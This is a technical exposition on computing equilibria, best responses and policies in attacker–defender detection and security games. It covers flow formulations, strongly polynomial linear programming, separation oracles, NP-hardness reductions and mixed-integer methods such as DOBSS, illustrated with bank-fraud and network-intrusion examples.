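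For 100 attacks and 10 types, N^5 is about 10^15, so the bound limits how fast the running time can grow but is not a reason to replace an ordinary solver. It does make Roussillon and Loiseau's statement literally true, because it bounds the number of operations for an equilibrium response in terms of m · |V| alone.

### When the multipliers cancel

In some games the multipliers disappear after a change of units, and an ordinary flow algorithm is enough. Suppose the detection loss is a product

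D_i(v) = x_i · y_v,

with one positive factor for the type and one for the attack. Let f_iv = p_i · x_i · α_v^i. Multiplying the condition for type i by p_i · x_i, and dividing the condition for attack v by y_v, gives

- Σ_v f_iv = p_i · x_i for every type i
- Σ_i f_iv = w(v)/y_v for every attack that the defender flags some of the time, with ≤ for attacks never flagged and ≥ for attacks always flagged.

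This is a transportation problem. Type i supplies p_i · x_i units, attack v requires w(v)/y_v units, and units can move only from a type to its most-rewarding attacks, with no gain or loss on the way. If f_iv is the number of units sent from type i to attack v in the solution, then α_v^i = f_iv/(p_i · x_i).

A maximum-flow algorithm solves the problem in two stages. It first sends flow only to attacks that the defender flags at least some of the time, up to w(v)/y_v each. If it cannot reach all of these limits, there is no equilibrium response. Otherwise it allows flow to the never-flagged attacks, up to their limits, removes the limit on the always-flagged ones, and sends as much of the remaining supply as it can. This second stage may reroute earlier flow, but it never reduces the total flow to any attack. If all the supply is sent, the result is an equilibrium response. Standard maximum-flow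 algorithms are strongly polynomial and far faster than the N^5 bound.

The product form arises naturally, with x_i = c_i and y_v = 1, if each type incurs its own fixed penalty c_i when caught, whichever attack it used. This extends the model of Dritsoula and colleagues to several types, which can still value the attacks differently.

The formula also has to hold only for the arcs in the network. In the example, the detection losses on a, b and c are 4, 8 and 12 for type 1 and 4, 10 and 6 for type 2. These six losses do not have the product form, but type 1 uses only a and c, and type 2 uses only a and b. Setting x_1 = x_2 = 1 and y = (4, 10, 12) therefore gives the right loss for all four arcs. Each type supplies 0.5, b needs 4/10 = 0.4, c needs 2/12 = 1/6, and a can take at most 14/4 = 3.5. Type 2 sends 0.4 to b and its remaining 0.1 to a, while type 1 sends 1/6 to c and its remaining 1/3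 to a. Dividing these amounts by 0.5 gives the same attack probabilities as before.

The test for the product form sets x_i = 1 for some type, follows the arcs to compute the factors of everything connected to it, and checks that the remaining arcs are consistent with those factors. A tree has no remaining arcs, so it always passes. The game in which the defender flags everything does not pass, because type 1's detection loss equals type 2's for a but is only 0.8 times as large for b. Its multipliers do not cancel, so the problem remains a generalised flow.

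For the investigator, checking whether records of past attacks fit best responses to a fixed policy is always a transportation problem. Type i has supply p_i, and each attack has a demand equal to its share of the recorded total. Detection losses help determine which arcs exist but do not multiply the flow.

### Computing the policy as well

Each main constraint of the defender's program, G_i + D_i(v) · π(v) ≥ U_i^u(v), contains two unknowns. Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1983 how to find a solution to any such system of inequalities in strongly polynomial time. This does not help the defender, who needs the lowest-cost solution and can already find a solution easily. In the example, caps of 10 and 8 with no flagging satisfy every constraint. Adding a limit on the cost, such as 5.8, would put all five unknowns into one inequality, so Megiddo's method would no longer apply.

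Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2024) solved the optimisation problem in *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero entries*. Their theorem covers both a program with two unknowns per inequality and its dual, in which each variable appears at most twice. It therefore gives a min-max policy and an equilibrium response for the detection game in strongly polynomial time. This is again an inference from the form of the constraints, since the paper does not cover such games.

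Their algorithm is an interior-point method. Such methods stay close to a curve, the central path, which runs through the interior of the set of permitted solutions to an optimal one. The algorithm moves in straight lines, so the number of steps depends on how many straight segments are needed to stay near the curve. That number is exponential for some linear programs, but for generalised flows with costs on the arcs it is at most polynomial in the size of the network.

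To bound the running time, we must limit the length of the numbers as well as the number of steps. If each step doubled the length of the numbers, 50 steps would multiply it by about 10^15. Ordinary rounding does not solve the problem, because the usual methods take more operations for longer numbers. Dadush and colleagues (2026) give the full details of a rounding step that avoids this. It keeps the numbers short by representing each intermediate point as a weighted average of a few corners of the permitted set, plus unbounded directions where there are any.

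### A strongly polynomial algorithm for every linear program

The ninth problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of mathematical problems for the next century was whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm. Dadush and colleagues still described the problem as open in a paper dated 20 October 2026. On 24 November, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which Kalai (2026) lists among several AI-driven advances in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the algorithm makes no random choices, and OpenAI formalised the key claims in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

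Earlier research had shown that, for some linear programs, no method that follows a central path can be strongly polynomial. A strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs must therefore do more than follow such a path.

Many solvers use the simplex method, which in its textbook form moves from corner to corner along the edges of the permitted set. On the same day, OpenAI proved that some sets have corners so far apart that no fixed power of the number of constraints bounds the number of steps, so this form of the method cannot run in polynomial time. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because the smallest example has about 10^(10^19) dimensions and real solvers do not follow the textbook method exactly. They commonly shift the limits of the constraints slightly, and she and her colleagues had already shown that a version of the simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial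 time.

The general algorithm changes little for the two basic programs of the detection game, which the results of 2013 and 2024 already covered. It is useful when extra conditions break the two-entry structure. Suppose the investigator wants to know whether past records fit an equilibrium and not merely best responses. Each probability then appears in three rows: one for its type, one for the balance condition and one for the recorded share of the attack. The small example has only one equilibrium response, which produces 43.3% a, 40% b and 16.7% c, so the investigator can compare the records with those shares directly. In a game with many equilibrium responses, the investigator has to solve the program.

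The advantage of having at most two nonzero entries per column is lost with three because, as Végh notes, every linear program has an equivalent form with at most three. To get this form, one can replace a variable that appears in many rows with a chain of copies, one for each row, and add equations setting neighbouring copies equal. Each copy then appears in one original row and at most two of the new equations. A strongly polynomial method for three entries per column would therefore have solved Smale's problem.

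The defender's program loses its structure just as easily. The min-max policy in the example flags 0.2 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 2/3, or about 18.7%, of innocent payments. A bank that could tolerate at most 10% would need the additional constraint

0.7 · π(a) + 0.2 · π(b) + 0.1 · π(c) ≤ 0.1,

which contains every detection probability at once. The theorem from 2024 does not cover a program with this constraint, but OpenAI's algorithm does.

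## When there are too many attacks to list

The algorithms so far need a list of all the attacks, but 60 yes-or-no features give about 10^18 of them. Routes through a network can be just as numerous. In *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) count about 6.6 × 10^18 routes in a network of only 20 junctions, each linked to all the others. Their simplified road map of southern Mumbai has about 250 junctions, 600 streets and at least 10^12 routes for an attacker.

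*Learning Generative Deception Strategies in Combinatorial Masking Games* (Wu, Kamhoua and colleagues, 2021) studies a defender who hides some attributes of its computers from an attacker. As the number of attributes grew, the linear program became too large to write down, and constraint generation helped only on tiny examples.

In some games with too many attacks to list, the attacker's best response is still easy to compute. Whether it is depends on how the payoffs relate to a short description of each attack.

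### Short descriptions of attacks

Suppose n numbers x_1, …, x_n describe each attack. With yes-or-no features, x_j is 1 if the attack has feature j and 0 otherwise. In a network, x_j is 1 if the route uses link j. Nobody has to list the attacks if two conditions hold:

- The payoff is linear in the description, meaning that it equals a constant plus c_1x_1 + … + c_nx_n.
- A fast algorithm can find the attack with the highest value of any such sum.

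The second condition is easy to meet if the attacker can choose every feature freely. The best attack then has exactly the features with positive c_j, so finding it takes 60 comparisons for 60 features.

Shortest-path algorithms can handle the requirement that the links of a route connect. Suppose the attacker knows where the sensors are, and the sensor on link e detects the attacker with probability p_e, independently of the others. The chance of getting through is the product of 1 − p_e over the links in the route. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* turns this product into a sum by giving each link the weight −log(1 − p_e), so that the safest route for the attacker is the shortest one. For example, a single link with a 30% chance of detection has weight 0.36, while two links with 10% each have a total weight of 0.21. The two-link route is better for the attacker,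 who gets through 81% of the time instead of 70%.

Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds the best route to every target in little more time than it takes to read the map. The attacker then only has to compare the targets. For each target, the payoff rises as a linear function falls, so minimising that function finds the best route even though the payoff itself is not linear. The method also works against a random policy if the defender decides separately for each link whether to watch it.

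In the detection game, the payoff U_i^u(v) − π(v) · D_i(v) contains a product, so it can be nonlinear even if U_i^u, π and D_i are all linear. Suppose a fraudster can submit any selection from k fake invoices. The fraudster gains the selection's total, s, if it passes and nothing if the defender flags it. The policy flags a selection with probability s/S, where S is the total of all k invoices. The expected payoff is then s · (1 − s/S), which is highest when s is half of S.

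Finding the best response therefore determines whether the invoices can be split into two groups with equal totals. This is the Partition problem, which is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

A nearly best response can still be easy to find. With invoices of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the fraudster's best selection is 6 + 9 = 15, half the total, with an expected payoff of 7.5. A selection worth 14 gives 7.47.

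### Separation and optimisation

Fast optimisation also helps with questions about mixtures of attacks. Suppose an investigator has records of how often past intruders used each link of a network and wants to know whether any mixture of routes fits them. Let y_e be the share of intruders who used link e, and let y be the list of these shares. Some mixture fits exactly when y is a weighted average of the routes' descriptions. These averages form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, which has one corner for every route. Checking y against all the corners would mean listing the routes again.

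Solving the separation problem for a polytope means either confirming that a point y belongs to it or finding a linear inequality that every point in the polytope satisfies and y violates. Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for separation yields one for optimising any linear function over the polytope, and vice versa. Xu notes that fast separation also makes it possible to solve the dual program.

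The ellipsoid method connects the two problems. It starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that is certain to contain a solution, and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, that constraint rules out at least half the ellipsoid. If the centre satisfies every constraint, the method discards the half with worse objective values. It then encloses the remaining part in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. The number of rounds depends on the number of unknowns and the number of digits in the input numbers, but not on the number of constraints.

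To solve the separation problem with an optimisation algorithm, we search for weights c that give y a higher weighted sum than any attack. Each attack gives one linear inequality in c. For any trial weights, the optimisation algorithm finds the attack with the highest sum. If that sum is below the sum for y, the weights show that y lies outside the polytope. Otherwise, the inequality for that attack is violated, and the ellipsoid method uses it to continue the search.

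In the detection game, computing a best response solves the separation problem for the defender's linear program, which requires G_i ≥ r_i(v) for every type and attack. Testing a proposed policy with caps G_i means computing each type's best response. If a type can gain more than its cap, its best attack gives a violated constraint. If none can, all m · |V| constraints hold. Constraint generation uses the same step, but the ellipsoid method also guarantees a polynomial number of rounds when the policy has a short description. *Solving Zero-Sum Games Using Best-Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* gives efficient algorithms for zero-sum games in which one player has n strategies and the other has any number. These algorithms need only a polynomial-time method for finding the other player's best response, or a good approximation to it.

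Xu also cites a result that limits how many attacks a mixture needs. If separation is fast, a polynomial-time algorithm can write any point of the polytope as a weighted average of at most n + 1 corners. With 600 links, the investigator would need at most 601 routes to reproduce any possible record.

These results require fast optimisation for all weights, including negative ones. This is possible in a network whose links all lead forward, such as a series of checkpoints. In a network with loops, optimising for all weights would include finding the longest route that never revisits a junction, which is NP-hard.

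### Correlated detection

The shortest-path method fails when the defender's choices on different links depend on one another. Suppose the defender watches each of two links half the time and always catches an intruder on a watched link. The chance of catching an intruder who uses both links depends on how often the defender watches both at once.

| How the defender watches the links | Chance of catching an intruder who uses both |
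|---|---|
| Both together or neither | 1/2 |
| Each independently of the other | 3/4 |
| Always exactly one, chosen at random | 1 |

If another route has a 60% chance of detection, the intruder should use the two links against the policy in the first row and the other route against the remaining two policies, even though each link has the same detection probability in all three rows. The detection probability π(v) of a whole route still determines the payoff, but each route has its own π(v).

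Choosing different link weights does not solve the problem. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* proves this with an intruder who passes through two stages and takes branch 0 or branch 1 in each. The defender watches branch 0 in both stages half the time and branch 1 in both stages the other half. An intruder who takes the same branch twice gets through half the time, while one who switches never does. If the probability of getting through were a product of one factor per link, the two factors for branch 0 would multiply to 1/2, and so would the two for branch 1. All four factors would then be positive, so an intruder who switches would sometimes get through.

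Adding up the links' detection probabilities can give arbitrarily bad results, as Jain and colleagues showed for an earlier method called RANGER. In their example, an intruder crosses one of three parallel links to reach a target worth 1, and can then cross one more link to reach a target worth H. With two guards and H = 100, RANGER guards each parallel link with probability 0.502 and the last link with probability 0.493. The sum, 0.995, suggests that an intruder who heads for the second target almost never succeeds and gains only 0.5 on average.

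But two guards always leave at least one of the three parallel links open. An intruder who picks one of these links at random gets through about 17% of the time, for an average gain of about 17. The defender could have limited the average gain to 2/3 by keeping one guard on the last link and placing the other on a random parallel link.

The errors were also large on real street maps. Jain and colleagues tested RANGER on parts of Mumbai's road network, with two guards and three targets worth 500 on average. With 45 junctions, RANGER gave a suboptimal policy in 90% of trials, and the defender lost an average of 215 more than under the best policy. With 129 junctions, the policy was suboptimal in every trial, and the average extra loss was 250.

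### Best responses that are NP-hard

Jain and colleagues proved that finding the best route against a random placement of guards is NP-hard, even with one starting point and one target. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a problem already known to be hard. The task in 3-SAT is to find out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is a statement like "x_1 is true, or x_2 is false, or x_3 is false". The researchers showed how to turn every 3-SAT puzzle into a network whose best route solves the puzzle.

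The network is a chain of steps, one for each clause and one for each variable. The step for a clause has three parallel links, each labelled with one of the clause's conditions. The step for a variable x has two parallel links, labelled "x is true" and "x is false". The defender picks one variable and one of its two values at random and blocks every link with that label. Any route must take one of the two links for each variable, so the defender blocks it at least half the time. The defender blocks the route exactly half the time only if it never uses contradictory labels, and in that case its labels satisfy every clause.

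With four variables and two clauses, the defender has only 8 placements, but there are 144 routes. The defender's policy is short enough to write down in full, and the difficulty comes entirely from the number of routes.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* proves that the problem stays hard even if each configuration contains only two sensors. The proof uses MAX-CUT, which asks how to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. Each point becomes a step in the intruder's route, with one branch for each group. Each of the m lines gives the defender two configurations, one for each way of putting the line's ends in different groups, and a configuration lets the intruder through only if the route separates the ends in that way. All 2m configurations are equally likely, so a route that separates c lines gets through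 with probability c/(2m). In a triangle, a route can separate at most two of the three lines, so the intruder's best chance is 2/6.

Choosing every branch at random is an easy way to get a rough answer to this problem. It separates half the lines on average, which gives a 25% chance of getting through. No route can have more than a 50% chance, so the random choice achieves at least half the best possible value on average.

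These proofs require the number of configurations to grow. If the defender mixes only L configurations of perfect sensors, one can take each set of configurations in turn, remove all the links they watch, and test whether any route remains. This takes 2^L tests, which is 8 for three configurations and about 10^15 for 50.

A similar limit applies to policies that mix classifiers. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) considers an attacker who can change an input by a limited amount before the defender draws one of n classifiers at random. It shows that the attacker can compute a best response in polynomial time if n is fixed and the classifiers are linear, meaning that each one checks whether a weighted sum of features is positive.

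They also describe the problem as NP-hard when n can grow, but their proof is about whether the attacker can make the defender's error probability exactly B, not how high the attacker can make it. The proof reduces Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to exactly B, to this question. In their construction, a single change makes every classifier wrong at once, so the attacker can easily reach the highest error probability.

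*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) argues that the attacker's maximum is hard to compute when the defender draws one of several linear classifiers with equal probability. The attacker wants a change that makes as many of the classifiers wrong as possible. This is equivalent to finding one linear classifier that correctly classifies as many given examples as possible, with the classifiers and the examples exchanging roles. That problem is NP-hard. The printed formula counts a score of exactly zero as an error, which would make the problem trivial, so the argument needs a strict inequality.

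Even with a linear payoff, a best response can be hard to compute if the permitted choices are hard to optimise over. *Escape Sensing Games* (Boehmer, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies a convoy that passes through a channel in a fixed order. The opponent, for example pirates, chooses which of its boats should intercept which ship, and its payoff is the total value of the intercepted ships. But each boat can handle only certain ships and needs τ steps to recharge after each interception.

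Boehmer and colleagues proved that even deciding whether the pirates can intercept every ship is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed plan can be checked quickly. They reduced Hitting Set to this problem. Hitting Set asks whether t elements can be chosen so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. Each element becomes a boat, and each set becomes a ship that only the boats for its elements can intercept. Other ships keep all but t boats busy, and the recharging time forces the same boats to do this in every round. The t boats left over must then intercept the ship that represents a set in each round, so their elements form a solution to Hitting Set.

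The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the recharging time τ is constant. An algorithm can go through the ships in order and store only which boats intercepted the last τ + 1 of them. Its running time is proportional to n · (k + 1)^(τ+2) for n ships and k kinds of boat. With 10 kinds of boat, the factor multiplying n is 14,641 for τ = 2 and about 3 trillion for τ = 10. Some large instances can also be solved quickly despite the problem's NP-hardness. In experiments, Boehmer and colleagues used integer programming to solve instances with up to 10,000 ships within a minute.

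An attacker who can hit several targets at once can decide about each one separately if the payoffs add up and there is no limit on the number of targets. Wang, Liu and Shroff's *Non-Additive Security Games* considers targets that depend on one another, such as parts of a power grid. With n targets, there are 2^n possible sets to attack, each with its own payoff. The paper rewrites these payoffs in terms of the extra benefit or cost of each combination. For example, if two targets are worth 3 and 4 separately but 10 together, the pair has an extra benefit of 3. The game has a short description if only a few combinations have an extra benefit or cost.

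A best response can be hard to compute even when the problem has a short description. Suppose every target is worth 1, there is no defence, and some pairs of targets conflict, so that the attacker loses 1 for each conflicting pair it hits. Dropping one target from such a pair never lowers the payoff, so some best response contains no conflicting pair. Finding that response is the NP-hard Independent Set problem, which asks for the largest set of targets with no conflicting pair. If the attacker can hit at most three of 100 targets, however, there are only 166,750 possible attacks, and checking each one is again enough.

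### Training the payoff caps on a sample

A defender who still has to choose a policy can use sampling when V is too large to list. The m payoff caps determine the whole policy. To choose them, the defender needs to know the average cost of false alarms, which they can estimate from a sample of past traffic.

Roussillon and Loiseau use sample average approximation. They take N samples whose origin is known. An attacker of type i adds G_i to the total cost, and an innocent sample v adds C_fa(v) · π_G(v). A linear program then finds the caps with the lowest average cost. The program's size depends on N and m, but not on |V|.

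The defender does not need to know P_0, p_a or the probabilities p_i, but it does need to know the payoffs for the sampled descriptions and the range of possible caps. The calculation uses past attackers' types but not what they did.

Even a small sample can give the exact answer. Suppose a sample of 10 draws from the game with attacks a, b and c contains one attacker of each type, six innocent draws of a, one of b and one of c. The estimated false-alarm weights are 15, 2.5 and 2.5 instead of 14, 4 and 2. The best caps are still 2 and 2, because lowering either would require flagging a, and raising either would reduce false alarms too little. But 35% of samples of this size contain no attacker of type 2, and the program then puts no limit on what that type can gain. With 100 draws, this happens only about 0.003% of the time.

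Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the probability of missing the exact optimum eventually falls exponentially as the number of samples N grows. They do not give the rate, and in some games the fall can be very slow. In the worst case, the average error still shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so quadrupling N halves the bound. This bound depends on how much the cost varies between samples, not on the number of possible attacks.

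They trained the caps for their card-payment game on all 284,807 payments, which took at most 15 minutes on a laptop. Nobody knows the true distribution behind these payments, so they measured the error in their artificial bank-fraud game, which has 25,692 possible amounts. They expressed the optimal loss as a percentage of the loss under the trained policy. With 5,000 samples, this percentage averaged close to 100%, although in most settings only about a fifth of the training sets gave the exact optimum. With 284,807 samples, every training set gave the exact optimum.

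In their random games with four attacker types and 19 features, they drew all payoffs and false-alarm costs at random between 10 and 20, so similar descriptions had unrelated values. Over 10 games with 20 training sets each, 100 samples were enough to get close to the optimal value. Training never found the exact optimum, because the best caps equal the rewards of particular attacks, and a small sample is very unlikely to include those attacks.

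The near-optimal values are less impressive than they look. With so many random payoffs, each type has some attack worth almost 20, so a defender who flagged nothing would lose about 20 per attack. Losses from false alarms are high in this game because 90% of the traffic is innocent, so if the four types are equally common, even the best policy reduces the loss only to about 19.7. Flagging nothing would therefore score about 98%. The bound on the error is better evidence that the method works for large V.

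### From the caps to an attack

Under a min-max policy built from the best caps, each type's highest payoff is exactly its cap, so the defender doesn't need to find any attacks to know how much each type can gain. With trained caps, no type can gain more than its cap, even from descriptions missing from the sample, because the formula for π_G covers every description.

The caps do not show which attack reaches them. Type i gets exactly G_i from an attack v only if

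π_G(v) = (U_i^u(v) − G_i) / D_i(v),

which means that no other type requires the defender to flag v more often. In the example, type 2 determines how often the defender flags b, so b reaches the cap for type 2 but not for type 1. Finding a suitable v among 2^k descriptions is still a search, and if the payoffs follow no pattern, there may be no better method than trying one description after another.

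Anyone who has the training sample can usually shorten this search. Suppose type i appears in the sample and its trained cap is above the lowest possible value. Some innocent description in the sample must then give type i exactly its cap. Otherwise, the defender could have reduced the cost by lowering the cap slightly, without flagging any sampled description more often. Scanning the sample therefore finds a best response to the trained policy. For four types and 100 samples, this requires computing at most 400 payoffs instead of 2.1 million.

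An equilibrium response can take much more space to write down than a best response, which needs only one attack. With a single attacker type, the equilibrium response has to include every attack that the defender flags some of the time. If there are 10^18 such attacks, there are too many probabilities to list.

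## When the defender's policy has to be computed as well

If the defender still has to choose the policy π, changing it can change which attacks each type prefers. The constraint that each type uses only its most rewarding attacks then contains the product of two unknowns, α_v^i and π(v), which a linear program does not allow.

The defender's program in the detection game avoids such products because the defender loses exactly what the attackers gain, so only the caps G_i matter, not which attacks reach them. With other payoffs, the defender's loss may depend heavily on which of two attacks a thief chooses, even if both are equally good for the thief.

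Choosing a policy can be hard even if every best response is easy to compute. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, an intruder who sees the sensors needs only a shortest-path algorithm, but finding the best places for a limited number of perfect sensors is NP-hard. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which both players choose a matching, a set of links in a network that have no endpoints in common. The follower wants the two matchings to share as many links as possible, while the leader wants to share links with a scrambled version of the follower's matching. Either player can compute a best response in polynomial time. In a zero-sum game this would be enough to compute the leader's best strategy too, but in this game even getting arbitrarily close to the leader's best payoff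 is NP-hard.

### Losses that are a multiple of the attackers' gains

One linear program still suffices if the defender loses k_i times what type i gains, where k_i is positive and the same for every attack. A bank's loss may differ from a thief's gain in this way because of insurance, for example. Roussillon and Loiseau note that their model remains valid in such cases. The defender's expected loss per attack becomes

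Σ_i p_i · k_i · G_i + Σ_v w(v) · π(v),

so the defender can use the same program with p_i · k_i in place of p_i. These weights need not add up to 1. To get the attack probabilities, one divides type i's multipliers by p_i · k_i.

Suppose the bank in the running example loses twice what type 2 gains, so that k_1 = 1 and k_2 = 2. The best policy is still (0, 0.6, 2/3), but type 2 now plays b 40% of the time instead of 80%. Each detection of b is now worth twice as much to the bank, so half as many attacks balance the false alarms.

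The policy itself can also change. If an insurer covers 80% of the losses from type 1, then k_1 = 0.2 and k_2 = 1. The bank should now flag b 40% of the time and never flag a or c. Type 1 can gain 10 and type 2 can gain 4, and the bank loses 0.1 · 10 + 0.5 · 4 + 4 · 0.4 = 4.6 per attack. Under the old policy it would lose 4.93.

### One type with unrelated payoffs

The method fails if the ratio of the bank's loss to the thief's gain varies from attack to attack. Suppose every attacker is type 1, and the bank recovers half the money from small and medium payments but has to pay a fee for missing a large one. It loses 1 if a goes undetected, 3 if b does and 12 if c does. It loses nothing on a detected attack, and the false-alarm weights are still 14, 4 and 2.

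A cap on the thief's gain no longer determines the bank's loss. If the bank flags only c, a third of the time, the thief expects 6 from either b or c. The bank's expected loss from attacks is 3 if the thief chooses b, but 12 · 2/3 = 8 if the thief chooses c.

The standard solution, which Blum and colleagues credit to Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), is to solve one linear program for each attack. Each program assumes that the thief chooses a particular attack v* and finds the best policy under which that choice is a best response. If L(v) is the bank's loss when v escapes, the program for v* is to

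minimise L(v*) · (1 − π(v*)) + Σ_v w(v) · π(v),

subject to U^u(v*) − π(v*) · D(v*) ≥ U^u(v) − π(v) · D(v) and 0 ≤ π(v) ≤ 1 for every v.

The thief's choice is fixed within each program, so no unknowns are multiplied together. The defender solves all |V| programs and keeps the policy with the lowest loss.

| Attack the thief should choose | Best policy (π(a), π(b), π(c)) | Bank's loss per attack |
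|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 1/2, 2/3) | 4.33 |
| b | (0, 0, 1/3) | 3.67 |
| c | (0, 1/2, 2/3) | 7.33 |

The bank does best by flagging c just often enough that the thief chooses b. At exactly 1/3, the thief is indifferent between b and c, and the usual convention breaks the tie in the bank's favour.

Committing to the policy lowers the bank's loss in this game. If both sides moved at once, the bank could use the same policy in equilibrium, but the thief would have to play c a sixth of the time to keep the bank willing to flag it. The bank would then lose 4.5 per attack instead of 3.67.

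The method works only if the attacker can put everything into a single attack. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016), in *Catcher-Evader Games*, point out that if the attacker can hit several targets at once, finding a Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard even with one type.

### Several types with unrelated payoffs

With m types, there is one program for each way of assigning an attack to every type, so three attacks and two types give 3² = 9 programs. The table shows the lowest loss for each pair of attacks if both types are again equally common and the bank's losses are 1, 3 and 12 whichever type attacks.

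| | Type 2 chooses a | Type 2 chooses b | Type 2 chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 chooses a | 4.73 | 4.58 | 20 |
| Type 1 chooses b | 20 | 3.67 | 20 |
| Type 1 chooses c | 6.23 | 6.08 | 11.07 |

The best policy is again (0, 0, 1/3), and both types choose b. The pairs with entries of 20 are best responses only if the bank flags everything, and false alarms then cost it 14 + 4 + 2 = 20.

The method solves |V|^m linear programs, where m is the number of types, so it runs in polynomial time when m is fixed but not when m is part of the input.

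### Why many types make the problem NP-hard

Li and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this growth unless NP-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms. They considered a Bayesian security game, which has several attacker types, and let each type attack only one target. Finding the defender's Stackelberg strategy is then strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even if all the numbers in the input are small.

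Their proof turns any Satisfiability problem, with clauses of any length, into such a game. The problem has n variables and h clauses, and the defender has n guards. For each variable x, the game has two targets, labelled "x" and "not x". It also has a bonus target, which gives the defender 1 if attacked, and a punishment target, which gives the defender an unlimited loss if attacked. An attack on any other target gives the defender 0.

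The attackers come in 3n + h equally likely types.

| Types | Number | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One for each labelled target | 2n | Attacks the bonus target if its own target is always guarded, and otherwise attacks its own target |
| One for each variable | n | Attacks the punishment target if both of the variable's targets are sometimes guarded, and otherwise attacks one that never is |
| One for each clause | h | Attacks the punishment target if all the targets named in the clause are sometimes guarded, and otherwise attacks one that never is |

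If the puzzle has a solution, the defender can always guard the n targets whose labels are false. The types for those targets attack the bonus target, nobody attacks the punishment target, and the defender's expected payoff is n/(3n + h).

Conversely, a defender who gets this payoff must always guard at least n labelled targets. The types for the variables prevent the defender from guarding both targets of any variable, so the defender always guards one target of each pair and never the other. The types for the clauses ensure that every clause has an unguarded target. Setting the unguarded labels to true therefore solves the puzzle.

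For example, the clauses "x_1 or x_2" and "not x_1 or x_2" give 6 targets and 8 types. Guarding "not x_1" and "not x_2" corresponds to making both variables true, and gives the defender 2/8 = 0.25. Guarding "not x_1" and "x_2" would leave no unguarded target in the second clause, so that clause's type would attack the punishment target.

This argument does not need the limit of n guards. If guarding the bonus and punishment targets has no effect on the attackers' payoffs, the types for the variables stop the defender from guarding more than n labelled targets. By the same construction, a detection game with unrelated payoffs is NP-hard even if false alarms carry no penalty and the defender can flag without limit. The hardness comes from having many attacker types whose payoffs are unrelated to the defender's.

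Approximation does not help in general. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, cites a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any useful fraction of the leader's best payoff in every Bayesian Stackelberg game, unless P = NP.

### One program with whole-number variables

Paruchuri and colleagues replaced the |V|^m linear programs with a single mixed-integer program called DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver). It uses the binary variables described earlier, where q_v^i = 1 means that type i chooses attack v.

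The defender's loss still contains a product of unknowns, because it depends on both the marked attack and that attack's detection probability. Paruchuri and colleagues remove the product by a change of variables. In the bank example, one can instead give each type a loss variable l_i and require

l_i ≥ L(v) · (1 − π(v)) − (1 − q_v^i) · M for every v.

For the marked attack, this forces l_i to be at least the bank's actual loss. For the others, M = 12 is large enough that the condition doesn't restrict l_i. Minimising Σ_i p_i · l_i + Σ_v w(v) · π(v) then gives the same answer as the nine programs: both types mark b, π = (0, 0, 1/3), and the loss is 3.67.

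The program has m · |V| binary variables, or 1,000 for 100 attacks and 10 types. There are 10^20 ways to mark one attack for each type, but the solver can usually rule out many at once. It first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which gives a lower limit on the defender's loss. It then fixes some of them at 0 or 1 and recalculates the limit. If the limit for a group of combinations is no lower than the loss of a solution already found, the solver discards the group. An unnecessarily large M weakens these limits, because a partly marked attack then has almost no effect on l_i.

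In the worst case, the search still takes exponential time. Paruchuri and colleagues found DOBSS faster than the most efficient earlier method, which also sometimes failed to find a feasible solution. DOBSS became the core of the scheduling system at Los Angeles airport, but in later tests by other researchers, it did not scale beyond ten types with 20 actions, or beyond 30 actions with five types. Several other mixed-integer formulations are now available, and *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game* (2024) addresses large games by adding variables during the search only when needed.

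### When the defender's own choices are hard

Even with one attacker type, a game can be hard because of restrictions on the defender. Xu considers security games in which only certain sets of targets can be guarded at the same time. The defender's best-response problem is to choose, for any given list of non-negative weights, the permitted set with the highest total weight. Its difficulty depends on the restrictions:

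- If k guards can go anywhere, the defender picks the k largest weights.
- If each guard can protect only certain targets, the defender solves a matching problem, which takes polynomial time.
- If each guard protects a whole group of targets and the groups overlap, the problem is NP-hard in general.

Xu proved that, for a fixed collection of permitted sets, either all of the following can be computed in polynomial time or none can: the defender's best response, the min-max strategy in zero-sum games, the Stackelberg strategy, and the best and worst Nash equilibria for the defender.

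One half of the proof uses the link between separation and optimisation. The linear program for the attacker's min-max strategy has one constraint for every permitted set. Computing the defender's best response either finds a violated constraint or shows that there is none, so the ellipsoid method can solve the program without listing every constraint. For a Stackelberg strategy, the same idea applies to each program that assumes a particular target.

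The other half shows that an algorithm for solving games can be used to find best responses. For any list of positive coverage probabilities x_v, we can build a zero-sum game in which the defender gets 1/x_v for stopping an attack on v and nothing otherwise. The defender can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 1 if and only if some policy covers every target v with probability at least x_v. Solving the game therefore tests whether the list is achievable, and a fast test can be turned into a fast optimisation algorithm.

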